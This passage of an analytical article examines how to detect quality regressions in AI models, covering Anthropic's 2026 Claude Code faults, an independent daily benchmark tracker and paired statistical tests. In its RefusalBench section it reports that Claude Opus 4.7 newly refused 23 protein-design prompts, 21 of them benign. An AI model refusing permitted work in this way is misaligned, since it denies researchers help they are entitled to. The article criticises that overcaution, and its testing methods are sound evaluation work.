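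From 26 March to 7 April, the lower default and the caching bug were both in effect. Users on medium effort who never left a session idle had only the first problem, users who had chosen high effort and left a session idle had only the second, and others had both or neither. Users reported different symptoms that started on different dates, so total complaints showed no clear jump that pointed to one change. Anthropic says that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The overlap could also hide a successful repair, because a user who got high effort back on 7 April could still see forgetfulness from the caching bug the next day and might reasonably conclude that the fix had done nothing.

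To find the cause of the last fault, Anthropic's engineers used ablation, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and repeating the tests. They ran a broader set of evaluations than before the release. The word limit lowered the score on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Removing a line from the full prompt can give a different result from adding it to the old prompt, because instructions interact. Anthropic says the word limit was harmful in combination with other prompt changes. In the invented example for GPT-4o, no single change was enough to make training favour flattery, but removing any one of the three from the combined model would fix the fault by lowering a flattering response's net score from +0.2 to -0.2. An ablation would therefore have revealed the problem, although it would have made all three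 changes look equally responsible. Ablation fails when two components are each sufficient to cause the fault, such as two instructions to be brief, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or an error margin for the 3% drop. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, and each version had its own set of tasks, detecting the drop with 80% power would take about 2,300 tasks per version (author's arithmetic). Testing many lines on many evaluations also makes it more likely that one of them shows a drop by chance. The matching drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, but not by as much as two independent tests would. Anthropic was still right to delete the instruction, because the main downside was longer answers, and a modest probability that the instruction did harm was enough to justify them.

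### Would the new safeguards have worked?

After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run them continuously on its live servers. These evaluations address faults like the misrouted requests, but they would not have caught the faults of 2026, because a test that sends requests straight to the model bypasses Claude Code.

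In April 2026, Anthropic therefore promised that more of its staff would use the exact version that customers get, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model, along with ablations, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the product less intelligent would also get a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which they stay in limited use long enough for faults to appear.

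A gradual rollout can separate the effects of overlapping changes if Anthropic assigns each change to users at random, as in an A/B test, because the other changes then affect both groups alike. A soak period with ordinary users would also have included many idle sessions, which the scripted tests lacked. But the canary groups of 2025 were a form of gradual rollout, and they did not prevent that episode. Someone still has to measure the right outcome separately for each kind of session.

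Anthropic can't count on complaints to reveal every drop in quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who pointed out that people notice a drop when they work with the tool directly, but in an automated process it can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

### The slow acknowledgement

Anthropic began investigating in early March and published its explanation seven weeks after the first change. In the meantime, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, denied that the company had secretly weakened the product. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), he said the company had lowered the default effort because users found that Claude used too many tokens (the units of text a model processes), and had announced the change in a pop-up. His explanation covered only one of the three faults.

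Many users were angry. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes customers who felt "gaslit" and some who cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but called the month's wait "crummy". LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident, not just a detailed explanation weeks later. Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency and said it had documented the causes in full.

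Anthropic defends the delay by saying that the first reports were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and that neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. A simple calculation supports the first claim. Suppose a company gets 400 complaints in an ordinary week, give or take about 20 by chance. A fault that triples the complaints from 5% of sessions would add 40, bringing the total to 440. If people complained independently, a total that high would occur by chance about one week in forty (author's arithmetic). It would have been more common for Claude, because one popular post can prompt hundreds of complaints and the number of users was growing quickly.

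Past experience also gave reason to doubt such complaints. The programmer Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, reported a real fault that had lasted 56.5 hours in August 2025, but noted that these complaints often turn out to be unfounded. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* mentions similar accusations in 2023 against OpenAI, which denied making significant changes to its released models.

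Some of the public evidence was poor. On 12 April, BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. An outside researcher replied, VentureBeat reported, that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from thirty. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be noise.

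Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, made a more substantial complaint on 2 April, when she published an analysis of 6,852 session files. She found that Claude had begun to edit code before reading enough of it, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Cherny disputed the second finding, saying that a recent change had hidden the reasoning without reducing it. The analysis also had a weak baseline. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a copy posted by benvanik, says in its introduction that most of the logs from January, the last good month, had been lost. The symptoms fit the faults that Anthropic later confirmed, but the decline in the logs began in February, before any of the three changes.

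Cherny, posting as bcherny, suspected that adaptive thinking, a feature introduced in February that lets the model decide how much to reason, was another cause. He examined five sessions in which users had reported invented answers. All had run at high effort, so the default effort setting did not explain them. The model had done no reasoning on the turns with invented answers, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five sessions chosen because of complaints can suggest where to look, but they can't show how common a fault is. Anthropic did not include adaptive thinking among its three causes, and one user who turned it off still got poor results.

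Complaints are hard to interpret, which explains why the diagnosis took weeks but doesn't justify the early reassurance. Anthropic's failure to reproduce the faults was weak evidence against the users' complaints, because its tests had little chance of detecting those faults. It could also have told users what it was investigating before it knew every cause, as it had done the year before. In *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its public status page, Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had resolved two faults and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Users who wanted an independent answer in spring 2026 had to rely on their own logs or on outside measurements, such as those from a tracker that gives Claude Code fifty tasks a day.

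## A daily fifty-task test of Claude Code

Marginlab, a company with no ties to the large AI developers, gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day and publishes the share it completes. It built the tracker in response to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem, hoping to catch similar declines early. In late January 2026, it reported a statistically significant decline.

The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems that Scale AI released. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab's description of its subset as "contamination-resistant", meaning the solutions are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

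Marginlab runs the tasks through the latest release of Claude Code, as a customer would, with the best model available. The test therefore covers the program's instructions and tools as well as the model, so a lower score could come from the program, the model or the servers. The baseline also has to change with each new model. The model was Opus 4.5 in January and later Opus 4.6.

Marginlab compares daily, weekly and monthly pass rates with a baseline. It treats each run as a Bernoulli trial, meaning that every run has the same chance of passing and no run affects another. It also publishes running times, costs and the number of tool calls. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* points out that these can show when the product needs more steps to solve the same tasks.

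### The alert of January 2026

At the end of January, the baseline was 58% and the latest day's pass rate was 50%. The 30-day rate was about 54%, over 655 runs. The standard errors, calculated from the baseline rate, are

one day: √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) ≈ 7.0 points

30-day window: √(0.58 × 0.42 / 655) ≈ 1.9 points

The day's fall of 8 points is only 1.1 standard errors, which is unremarkable. The smaller fall over the longer window is about 2.1 standard errors, just past the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Marginlab therefore flagged the monthly decline and not the daily one. (These calculations, and the later ones based on the tracker's pass rates, are the author's arithmetic.)

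The two windows are good at detecting different faults. The table assumes a baseline of exactly 58% and 50 runs every day.

| Window | Runs | Smallest fall flagged | Chance of flagging a lasting 4-point fall | Chance of flagging a 10-point fall that lasts two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.7 points | 10% | 34% on each of the two days |
| Week | 350 | 5.2 points | 32% | 18% |
| Month | 1,500 | 2.5 points | 88% | 8% |

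A monthly average hides a short, deep fault but can reveal a slight, lasting one that hardly shows in a single day's results. An alert on the monthly figure alone therefore fits a lasting decline, if there was a decline at all. But the January window covered much less than a full month, since 655 runs are only about 13 days' worth at fifty a day.

### The baseline is also an estimate

The 2.1 standard errors depend on treating 58% as the exact pass rate before the decline. Readers objected to this in a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, republished by the site frontpage. One of them, crazygringo, argued that Marginlab seemed to count the uncertainty in only one of the two rates. The correct comparison needs an interval for the difference. If the baseline comes from m runs, the standard error of the fall is

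SE = √( 0.58 × 0.42 / m + 0.54 × 0.46 / 655 )

If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, and the fall is only 1.5 standard errors. For the fall to remain significant, the baseline would need about 6,500 runs, or 130 days of testing at 50 a day, but Opus 4.5 had been available for little more than two months. Unless Marginlab ran a far larger test to set its baseline, the alert did not meet the 5% standard.

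Marginlab's later thresholds, for Opus 4.6, have a similar problem. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists them as 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. At a pass rate of about 55%, the simple formula matches the first threshold but gives 5.2 and 2.6 points for the other two. Allowing for uncertainty in the baseline would make all three larger.

Another reader asked why the graph began on 8 January, when Opus 4.5 had been out since November, and whether that date was an unusually high point. Someone replied that the testing had probably just started then. The answer matters because scores tend to fall after a baseline chosen for being high, even if nothing changes.

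### Thirteen attempts at the same fifty tasks

The 655 runs were roughly 13 attempts at each of 50 tasks, some of which Claude Code nearly always solves and others almost never. The simple standard error treats the runs as independent, with the same chance of success, so it can be too large or too small.

Suppose Claude Code has a 90% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, a 50% chance on another 20 and a 10% chance on the last 10. The average is 58%. An attempt at an easy or a hard task has a fairly predictable result, so the total varies less from day to day than the coin model implies. The standard error for 655 runs is 1.5 points instead of 1.9. If the baseline used the same tasks and the same number of runs, the January fall would be 1.8 standard errors rather than 1.5.

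It also understates the noise because all the runs on one day share the same release of Claude Code and similar server conditions. If these conditions moved the true pass rate up and down by about 4 points from day to day, without any lasting decline, the added variation over 13 days would bring the January result back to 1.5 standard errors. Testing on more days would reduce this part of the error, but doing more runs on the same day would not.

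A decline on the 50 tasks may not extend to other tasks. The pass rate falls by four percentage points if two tasks that used to pass every day now fail every day. Claude Code then has a repeatable fault, but perhaps one that few users will ever meet. The pass rate can fall by the same amount if all 50 tasks become slightly less likely to pass, in which case the fault is probably general. Only comparing the results task by task can distinguish the two cases.

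### False alarms from repeated looks

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison, and Marginlab makes a new one every day. If the 30 daily results in a month are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one significant difference is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Some of those differences would be improvements. If only falls are counted, the chance of a false alarm is 2.5% on each day, and the chance of at least one over 30 days is 53%.

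The weekly and monthly comparisons add more chances of a false alert, but fewer than the same number of independent comparisons would, because today's 30-day average contains nearly the same runs as yesterday's. In January the monthly figure was still a growing total. If nothing has changed, someone who checks such a total on each of 13 days has roughly a 21% chance of seeing a significant difference at least once, and about half that chance of seeing a significant fall. A false monthly alert is therefore less likely than a false alert among 30 daily comparisons, but still more likely than the nominal 5%.

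A sequential test avoids the problem by setting stricter limits in advance. AI Stupid Level, another public tracker, uses a method designed for repeated checks. Its *claude opus 5* (2026) describes a Page-Hinkley detector, which adds up deviations from the running average and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. A run of slightly bad days can trigger the alarm, though one bad day usually doesn't. On 13 November 2026, with about 50 days of history, the detector had found no sustained decline in Claude Opus 5. Its false alarm rate depends on where the operators set the limit.

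### Could a two-day fault explain the decline?

The alert seemed to be confirmed quickly. Thariq, from the Claude Code team, wrote in the frontpage discussion that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the program on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. The fault was in the harness, the software around the model that manages its instructions and tools. When asked, Thariq said that Anthropic had internal tests for such declines, but that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for so many kinds of work. The team had since added tests for this fault.

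A two-day fault could not easily have caused the whole decline. Lowering the average of 655 runs from 58% to 54% takes about 26 extra failures. Two days provide only 100 runs, so the pass rate on those days would have had to drop to about 32%. The latest daily pass rate was 50%. If Claude Code scored 50% on both days, the fault lowered the 30-day average by 1.2 points, less than a third of the reported fall.

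The fault may still have pushed the result past the threshold. Without those two days, the other 555 runs would have a pass rate of 54.7%, which is 1.6 standard errors below the baseline even if the baseline is exact. The most plausible explanation may be a small real fault combined with either an unlucky fortnight or a baseline that was slightly too high. A second, longer decline is also possible, but Thariq's statement does not confirm one.

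Many people in the discussion suspected instead that Anthropic was secretly serving a cheaper model at busy times. Anthropic had already denied reducing quality because of demand. A user called antirez argued that such a switch would make the graph jump between two levels like a "square wave", and that the observed changes were too small and irregular. But at 50 runs a day, the difference between two daily scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so even a 10-point square wave would be hard to see. He also suggested testing a cheaper Claude model alongside Opus, which is a better idea because it would show how low the scores should fall if Anthropic had made the switch.

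### When the servers change the score

On 5 February, a week after the alert, Anthropic published *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), an experiment on how much the test machines can affect a coding score. In an agentic test, the model writes programs, installs software and runs it, so the machine's memory and processing power affect what it can do. The experiment compared six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a statistically significant difference.

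Raising the resource limit to three times the recommendation cut failures of the test machinery from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Raising it further increased the success rate by almost 4 percentage points, while these failures fell by only 1.6. The extra resources had made the test easier by letting the model use solutions that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries instead of writing the calculations itself.

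The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, an older test related to the one Marginlab uses. Anthropic gave the model up to five times the usual memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. It did not report a significance level for the rise. If each setting had 2,270 independent attempts, the difference would have a standard error between 1 and 1.5 points (author's arithmetic), so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the measured rise.

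This study can't explain the January alert by itself. A machine with too little memory lowers every day's score by a similar amount, including the baseline, so it creates a false decline only if the machine changes. Even a change as large as the one in Anthropic's SWE-bench experiment would account for less than half of the 4 points. But Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the test conditions match, and it recommends testing at several times of day and on several days. It had noticed informally that pass rates vary with the time of day but had not measured by how much.

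Whether a slow or overloaded server counts as noise depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher comparing two models wants to exclude its effects, but a customer who pays for Claude Code may want to include them, since the work suffers whatever the cause. One participant in the frontpage discussion sensibly suggested that the test should wait and retry when an overloaded service returns an error, as a user would, but count the failure when the service silently gives a worse answer.

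### More runs, and their price

The most prominent criticism in the discussion came from ofirpress, a co-creator of SWE-bench, who attributed much of the movement in the scores to the small sample and random events such as overloaded servers. He recommended running 300 tasks instead of 50, and repeating the set five or ten times a day. Under the coin model, five runs of 300 tasks, or 1,500 results, would reduce the daily standard error from 7.0 to 1.3 points. More tasks would also make the result more representative, and spreading the runs over the day would average out busy periods.

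Cost is the obstacle to a larger daily test. When another user asked whether 50 tasks a day were enough, the tracker's operator conceded that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and said that the weekly figures were more sensitive. At Anthropic's usual rates, 50 runs a day would cost $100 to $150, but Marginlab instead used a subscription for $200 a month. The programme that ofirpress proposed would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day at the usual rates. Anthropic could afford that far more easily than an outside tester, but then the test would no longer be independent.

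The tracker would miss some faults however many runs it made. At one point during the complaints of spring 2026, it reported normal performance. Its runs never sit idle, so they could not have triggered the caching bug that Anthropic later confirmed. A test from a single account can also miss a change that Anthropic has made for only some users. Several participants worried that Anthropic might recognise the test and give it better service. They offered no evidence of this, but varying the accounts would guard against both problems.

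### What the alert could justify

The strength of the January evidence depends heavily on how precisely the baseline is known. If the 58% baseline was exact, the observed fall was about 8.5 times as likely under a true fall of 4 points as under no change. If the baseline was estimated from another 655 runs, the ratio was only 2.9. Someone who had put the chance of such a decline at 20% before the alert would raise it to 68% in the first case and 42% in the second. Repeated looks at the data and dependence between runs make even these figures uncertain.

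A probability of 42% does not support an accusation that Anthropic had weakened its product, but it can justify a response that takes little effort. Some users had already gone back from version 2.0.76 of Claude Code to version 2.0.62, which is easy to do and to reverse but helps only if the fault is in the program. For Anthropic, the alert was a good reason to run a larger test.

Marginlab could separate faults in the Claude Code program from other causes by running an old release alongside the latest one, with the same model and tasks. One participant suggested also running an openly available model as a control. If its score fell too, that would suggest a problem with the test. Each control would need its own daily runs, so on a fixed budget Marginlab could run the latest release fewer times.

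## Comparing two versions prompt by prompt

Marginlab compares average pass rates, ignoring which tasks passed each time. A developer who still has both versions of a model can use that information by giving them the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon built a test for degradation on this idea. They designed it for changes that make a model cheaper to run, such as quantization, but it works equally well for new weights or instructions, as long as every answer gets a pass or a fail.

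### How the test works

Suppose a safety test has 200 prompts, of which the old version passes 190 and the new one 182. Each prompt belongs in one of four cells:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 178 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 6 |

The test discards the 184 prompts on which the versions agree, because they affect both scores equally. The other 16 are flips. Let b be the number of flips for the worse (12) and c the number for the better (4). The new version is truly worse than the old one exactly when a flip is more likely to be for the worse than for the better. If the versions are equally good, each flip is like the toss of a fair coin, and the p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

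p = [ C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c) ] / 2^(b+c)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of n. For 12 flips out of 16, this gives (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536, or about 0.038, which is significant at the 5% level. A test that treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of prompts gives about 0.058, which is not. (All figures for this example are the author's arithmetic.)

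The statistician Quinn McNemar published the original test in 1947. Its statistic, (b − c)² / (b + c), approximately follows a known distribution when there are many flips, and the test detects changes in either direction. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact form of the test, which remains valid with few flips. Their form is also one-sided, which halves the p-value whenever the new version has the lower score. This is legitimate if the team decides before seeing the results to look only for declines.

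The test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than five flips. Even if there are four flips and all are for the worse, a fair coin would come up heads four times in a row one time in 16. A small set of prompts that both versions almost always pass may therefore produce too few flips to raise an alarm.

### What pairing gains

To find the uncertainty of the difference between the scores, count each flip for the worse as 1, each flip for the better as −1 and every other prompt as 0. The average of these numbers over N prompts is the fall in the pass rate, and its variance is

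Var = [ P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)² ] / N

where P_b and P_c are the probabilities of a flip for the worse and for the better. If the versions are equally good, P_b equals P_c, and the variance is simply the probability of a flip divided by N.

The formula for separate sets of prompts adds the variances of the two scores. This overstates the uncertainty in their difference when both versions answer the same prompts, because an unusually hard set of prompts lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. When pass rates are around 50% and the versions get different results on 10% of prompts, which Kübler and colleagues consider typical of their benchmarks, the formula gives a standard error about 2.2 times too large.

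Pairing helps less when pass rates are high, as they usually are in refusal tests. In the 200-prompt example, it lowers the standard error only from 2.5 points to 2.0. If the true rates equalled those in the table, the exact paired test would detect the decline about 57% of the time, compared with 47% for the unpaired test. Pairing is worth doing because it requires nothing extra, but it can't replace a larger set of prompts.

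### Flips without a change to the model

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on six public benchmarks with 25,282 examples, covering reasoning, science, mathematics and following instructions. They first made four changes that should not affect the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They ran the same command again, used different serving software, ran the model on one chip instead of eight, and moved it to an older type of chip. Depending on the change, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the examples flipped between right and wrong. The rerun produced 331 flips, 163 for the worse and 168 for the better, and all but three were in the mathematics benchmark. The test correctly raised no alarm for any of the four changes.

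In small samples, the share of verdicts that flip can be far larger. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest of Claude Opus 5 on 18 items that each contained a flaw. The number of items the model rejected barely changed, from nine in the first run to eight in the second, but its verdict changed on seven items. Someone who looked only at those seven might think the model had changed a lot.

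Details of the setup also cause flips. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that moving the date in the system prompt forward by one day changed whether some answers were correct, and detected no difference between this effect and that of changing the batch size. Both versions should therefore receive the same date.

Stored answers from the old version can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of models that check citations, sent the same inputs to two Claude models in May and September 2026, with the same model names and settings. Only 90% of Opus's labels and 75% of Sonnet's matched between the two months. The study doesn't establish the cause, but the mismatch is a reason to rerun the old version alongside the new one.

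### Real declines and fixed rules

Kübler and colleagues then tested 13 models that engineers had compressed or otherwise altered to run faster. The table gives some of their results, with a rerun for comparison. Activations are the intermediate values in a model's calculations, and the cache holds values that the model reuses while writing an answer. A negative fall means an improvement.

| Model | Change | Fall in pass rate (points) | Share of examples that flipped | p-value |
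|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None (rerun) | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B | 8-bit floating-point weights and activations | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B | 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.000017 |
| Llama 8B | 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.00000000000001 |
| Llama 70B | 8-bit integer weights and activations | 0.61 | 4.2% | 0.000013 |
| Llama 70B | 8-bit cache | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |

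The second and third rows show why the direction of the flips matters more than their number. The two altered models flipped on almost the same share of examples. The model in the second row had 1,095 flips for the worse and 1,106 for the better. The model in the third row had 1,241 for the worse and 1,042 for the better, an imbalance that chance would very rarely produce in so many flips.

The researchers compared their test with two rules of thumb taken from remarks in a 2024 paper by Dutta and colleagues, who had not proposed them as formal tests. One rule flags a model as degraded if its accuracy falls by more than 2 points, and the other does so if at least 5% of its answers flip. When the researchers pooled all the examples, seven of the 13 altered models had a significant fall in accuracy. The 2-point rule flagged only two of the seven. The 5% rule flagged five, but it also flagged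 four models with no significant fall (author's count).

A model whose score did not fall significantly may still have declined slightly. For the 8-bit floating-point version of Llama 8B, the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 0.4 points to a fall of 0.3 points (author's arithmetic). This interval rules out a large decline on these benchmarks.

The evidence for the 0.29-point fall in the 70B model is weaker than for the others. Kübler and colleagues combined the benchmarks in three ways, which gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Multiplying the smallest by three to allow for the three attempts gives 0.075, which is not significant at the 5% level. They write in the abstract that falls of 0.3% can be "confidently attributed" to degradation, which is too strong for this result. The 0.61-point fall in the same model remains clearly significant after the correction.

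The largest drop was in Llama 70B's pass rate, which fell from 57% to 18% with 4-bit weights. The model was probably not the cause. The drop was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the model in different serving software, so they suspected a bug in the first program. A developer who saw only the p-value might have discarded usable weights.

Even a fall that is certainly real may be too small to matter. The 95% interval for the 8-bit cache on Llama 8B runs from about 0.4 to 1.2 points (author's arithmetic), and a company might accept that for a cheaper service. Kübler and colleagues agree that an altered model can be useful despite some loss. A small difference in the totals can also hide flips that are mostly in one direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared kinds of pushback that make a model abandon its answer. Two kinds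 differed by less than one point overall, but the paired test gave an odds ratio of 0.30, meaning that flips in one direction were about three times as common as in the other. That is only possible if such flips are rare, so the practical effect may be small even when the direction is clear.

### Combining several benchmarks

A developer who tests six benchmarks separately has six chances of a false alarm. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to reach a single decision.

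The pooled test adds up the flips from all the benchmarks and treats them as one large set. It is the most sensitive method when a change harms every benchmark a little. Unlike the other two methods, it also gives the same result however the developer divides the prompts into groups. But a large benchmark with no decline can hide a decline in a small one.

The max-drop test looks for the benchmark with the clearest decline. For benchmark i, it calculates

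z_i = ( b_i / (b_i + c_i) − 0.5 ) / √( 0.25 / (b_i + c_i) )

which is the number of standard errors by which the share of flips for the worse exceeds one half. It takes the largest of these values and then simulates fair coin tosses for all the benchmarks many times, to see how often the largest value would be at least as high by chance. This method is best when a change harms only one benchmark.

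Fisher's method, which dates from the 1930s, first calculates a p-value for each of the T benchmarks and then combines them:

χ² = −2 × [ ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(p_T) ]

If nothing has changed, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. Several moderately low p-values can make the sum significant even if none is significant alone. In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, Fisher's method did fairly well both when every benchmark declined and when only one did, though it wasn't the best method in either case.

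The tests gave different results for Llama 8B with 8-bit weights and unaltered activations. The pooled p-value was 0.21, but the max-drop p-value was 0.014, mainly because of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which 17 flips were for the worse and 4 for the better. Kübler and colleagues suggest reporting a degradation if any of the three tests is significant, so by their rule this model has degraded. But that rule could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time when each test uses the 5% level, and they tested many models. It would be sensible to run more science questions before rejecting the model.

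The choice between these methods can determine whether a team detects a decline in safety. Suppose a team adds a refusal test to the six benchmarks on which the 8-bit floating-point version of Llama 8B showed no decline. On the refusal test, 20 flips are for the worse and 5 for the better. The pooled test then has 1,115 flips for the worse and 1,111 for the better, with a p-value of about 0.47, so it does not detect the decline in refusals, because flips on the capability questions far outnumber those on the refusal test. The max-drop test gives a p-value of about 0.01 (author's arithmetic). A team that cares about refusals should test them separately, or at least use a method that can detect a decline in one benchmark. It should also fix the grouping before it sees the results.

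### Dropping prompts that never flip

Since the test ignores prompts on which the versions agree, a team can save money by not running prompts that are unlikely to flip. Let δ be the fall in the pass rate and f the share of prompts that flip. For large N, the power of the test depends on

signal-to-noise ratio = δ × √(N / f)

If the team could remove exactly the prompts on which the versions agree, N × f prompts would remain, all of which flip. The fall would become δ / f. The ratio would then be (δ / f) × √(N × f), which equals the original value, so the smaller test would be just as powerful.

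Nobody knows in advance which prompts will flip, so Kübler and colleagues guessed from how consistently the original Llama 8B answered. They ran it ten times on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions on many subjects, at a temperature high enough to vary the answers. They then removed the 5,604 questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, which cut the test almost in half. (Subtraction leaves 6,428 questions, but the paper gives 6,807 and doesn't explain the difference.) The shorter test kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache.

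The method first requires ten runs of the full set, or about 120,000 answers. Each later test of an altered model needs about 5,600 fewer answers, so the method reduces the total only after roughly 21 tests (author's arithmetic). It suits a company that compares many compressed versions of one model, but not one checking a single update.

Trimming also changes what the score means. A model that refuses 95% of a full set of dangerous prompts may refuse a much smaller share of the trimmed set, because the team has removed the prompts it always refuses. The trimmed score can still show whether a new version is worse than the old one, but the team can't compare it with a minimum score set for the full test.

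The bigger risk for safety is that the prompts whose results vary at random may not be the ones a fault affects. Rounding errors are unlikely to change the result on a prompt that a model refuses ten times out of ten, but new training or a new instruction could remove that refusal completely. The most dangerous requests are often ones that a good baseline refuses every time, so trimming the stable prompts would remove them. A team could keep all of its most serious prompts and a random sample of the other stable ones, though it would then have more prompts to run.

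### Paired tests of refusals

Kübler and colleagues tested only capabilities, but several studies from 2026 apply paired tests to refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* found drops in refusals when models had tools, all of them significant by McNemar's test. The weakest result was for Kimi K2.5 on one set, where 236 prompts flipped towards compliance and 192 towards refusal (p = 0.038).

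*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave three successive versions of Claude Opus the same 141 prompts about protein design, five times each. Based on the majority verdict for each prompt, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 agreed on all of them. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability that all 23 would be towards refusal would be about one in 8 million (author's arithmetic).

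The refusal rate rose from 75% to 91% with Opus 4.7, but 21 of the 23 new refusals were for benign requests, and the earlier versions had already refused every prompt in the most dangerous category. The change made the model less useful to biologists without making it better at recognising danger in this test. Counting every refusal as a pass would make the new version look safer. A team should therefore count an answer to a harmless request as a pass and a refusal of it as a failure, and report the harmless and dangerous prompts separately.

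The published significance test for the Opus versions wrongly treats the five answers to each prompt as independent pairs, which gives 112 flips towards refusal and one in the other direction. Kübler and colleagues explain why repeated answers to one prompt are not independent. Suppose six of ten flips are for the worse, which gives a p-value of 0.38. If a team repeats the test ten times and gets identical answers each time, it will count 60 out of 100, and the p-value will fall to 0.03 although the team has learned nothing (author's arithmetic). The flaw doesn't change the conclusion about Opus, because even without the repetitions, all 23 flips went in the same direction, which is overwhelming evidence.

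The correct method is to average the scores of each version's answers to a prompt and take the difference between the two averages. Kübler and colleagues then use a permutation test. The test randomly chooses, for each prompt, whether to swap the two versions' averages, and then recalculates the mean difference across prompts. It repeats this many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed mean difference.

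*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with compressed copies prompt by prompt, using 8-bit copies as a control. When the models were given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 8-bit copies got a different verdict from the originals on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful answers did not change significantly. Changed verdicts alone are therefore as poor a sign of degradation for refusals as they are for capabilities.

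Two of the 4-bit copies did change, in opposite directions. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering, the original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45% and the 4-bit copy with 35%. The 4-bit copy refused 54 prompts that the original complied with, and complied with 13 that the original refused. A paired test gave a p-value below one in a million. An unpaired test of the same results would give about 0.003 (author's arithmetic). The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so Kaya does not consider it safer. When given the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content on 24% of requests, up from 18% for the original.

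The estimated size of the second change depends heavily on the grader. The grading model's labels put the rise in the harmful share at 6 points, while human labels put it at 19, with an interval from 6 to 33. The grading model often missed replies that began to comply just before they reached the length limit. Kaya was the only human labeller, so the larger estimate isn't definitive either. Pairing removes luck in the choice of prompts, but it can't correct for harmful replies that the grader misses.

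Outsiders can easily check a paired test if the developer publishes the two flip counts, because the exact p-value depends only on them. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), another study of refusals, prints them beside every result for this reason. Pass rates alone aren't enough. In the 200-prompt example, scores of 190 and 182 could come from 8 flips for the worse and none for the better, which gives a p-value of 0.004, or from 18 for the worse and 10 for the better, which gives 0.09 (author's arithmetic).

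### Why capability tests can't stand in for safety tests

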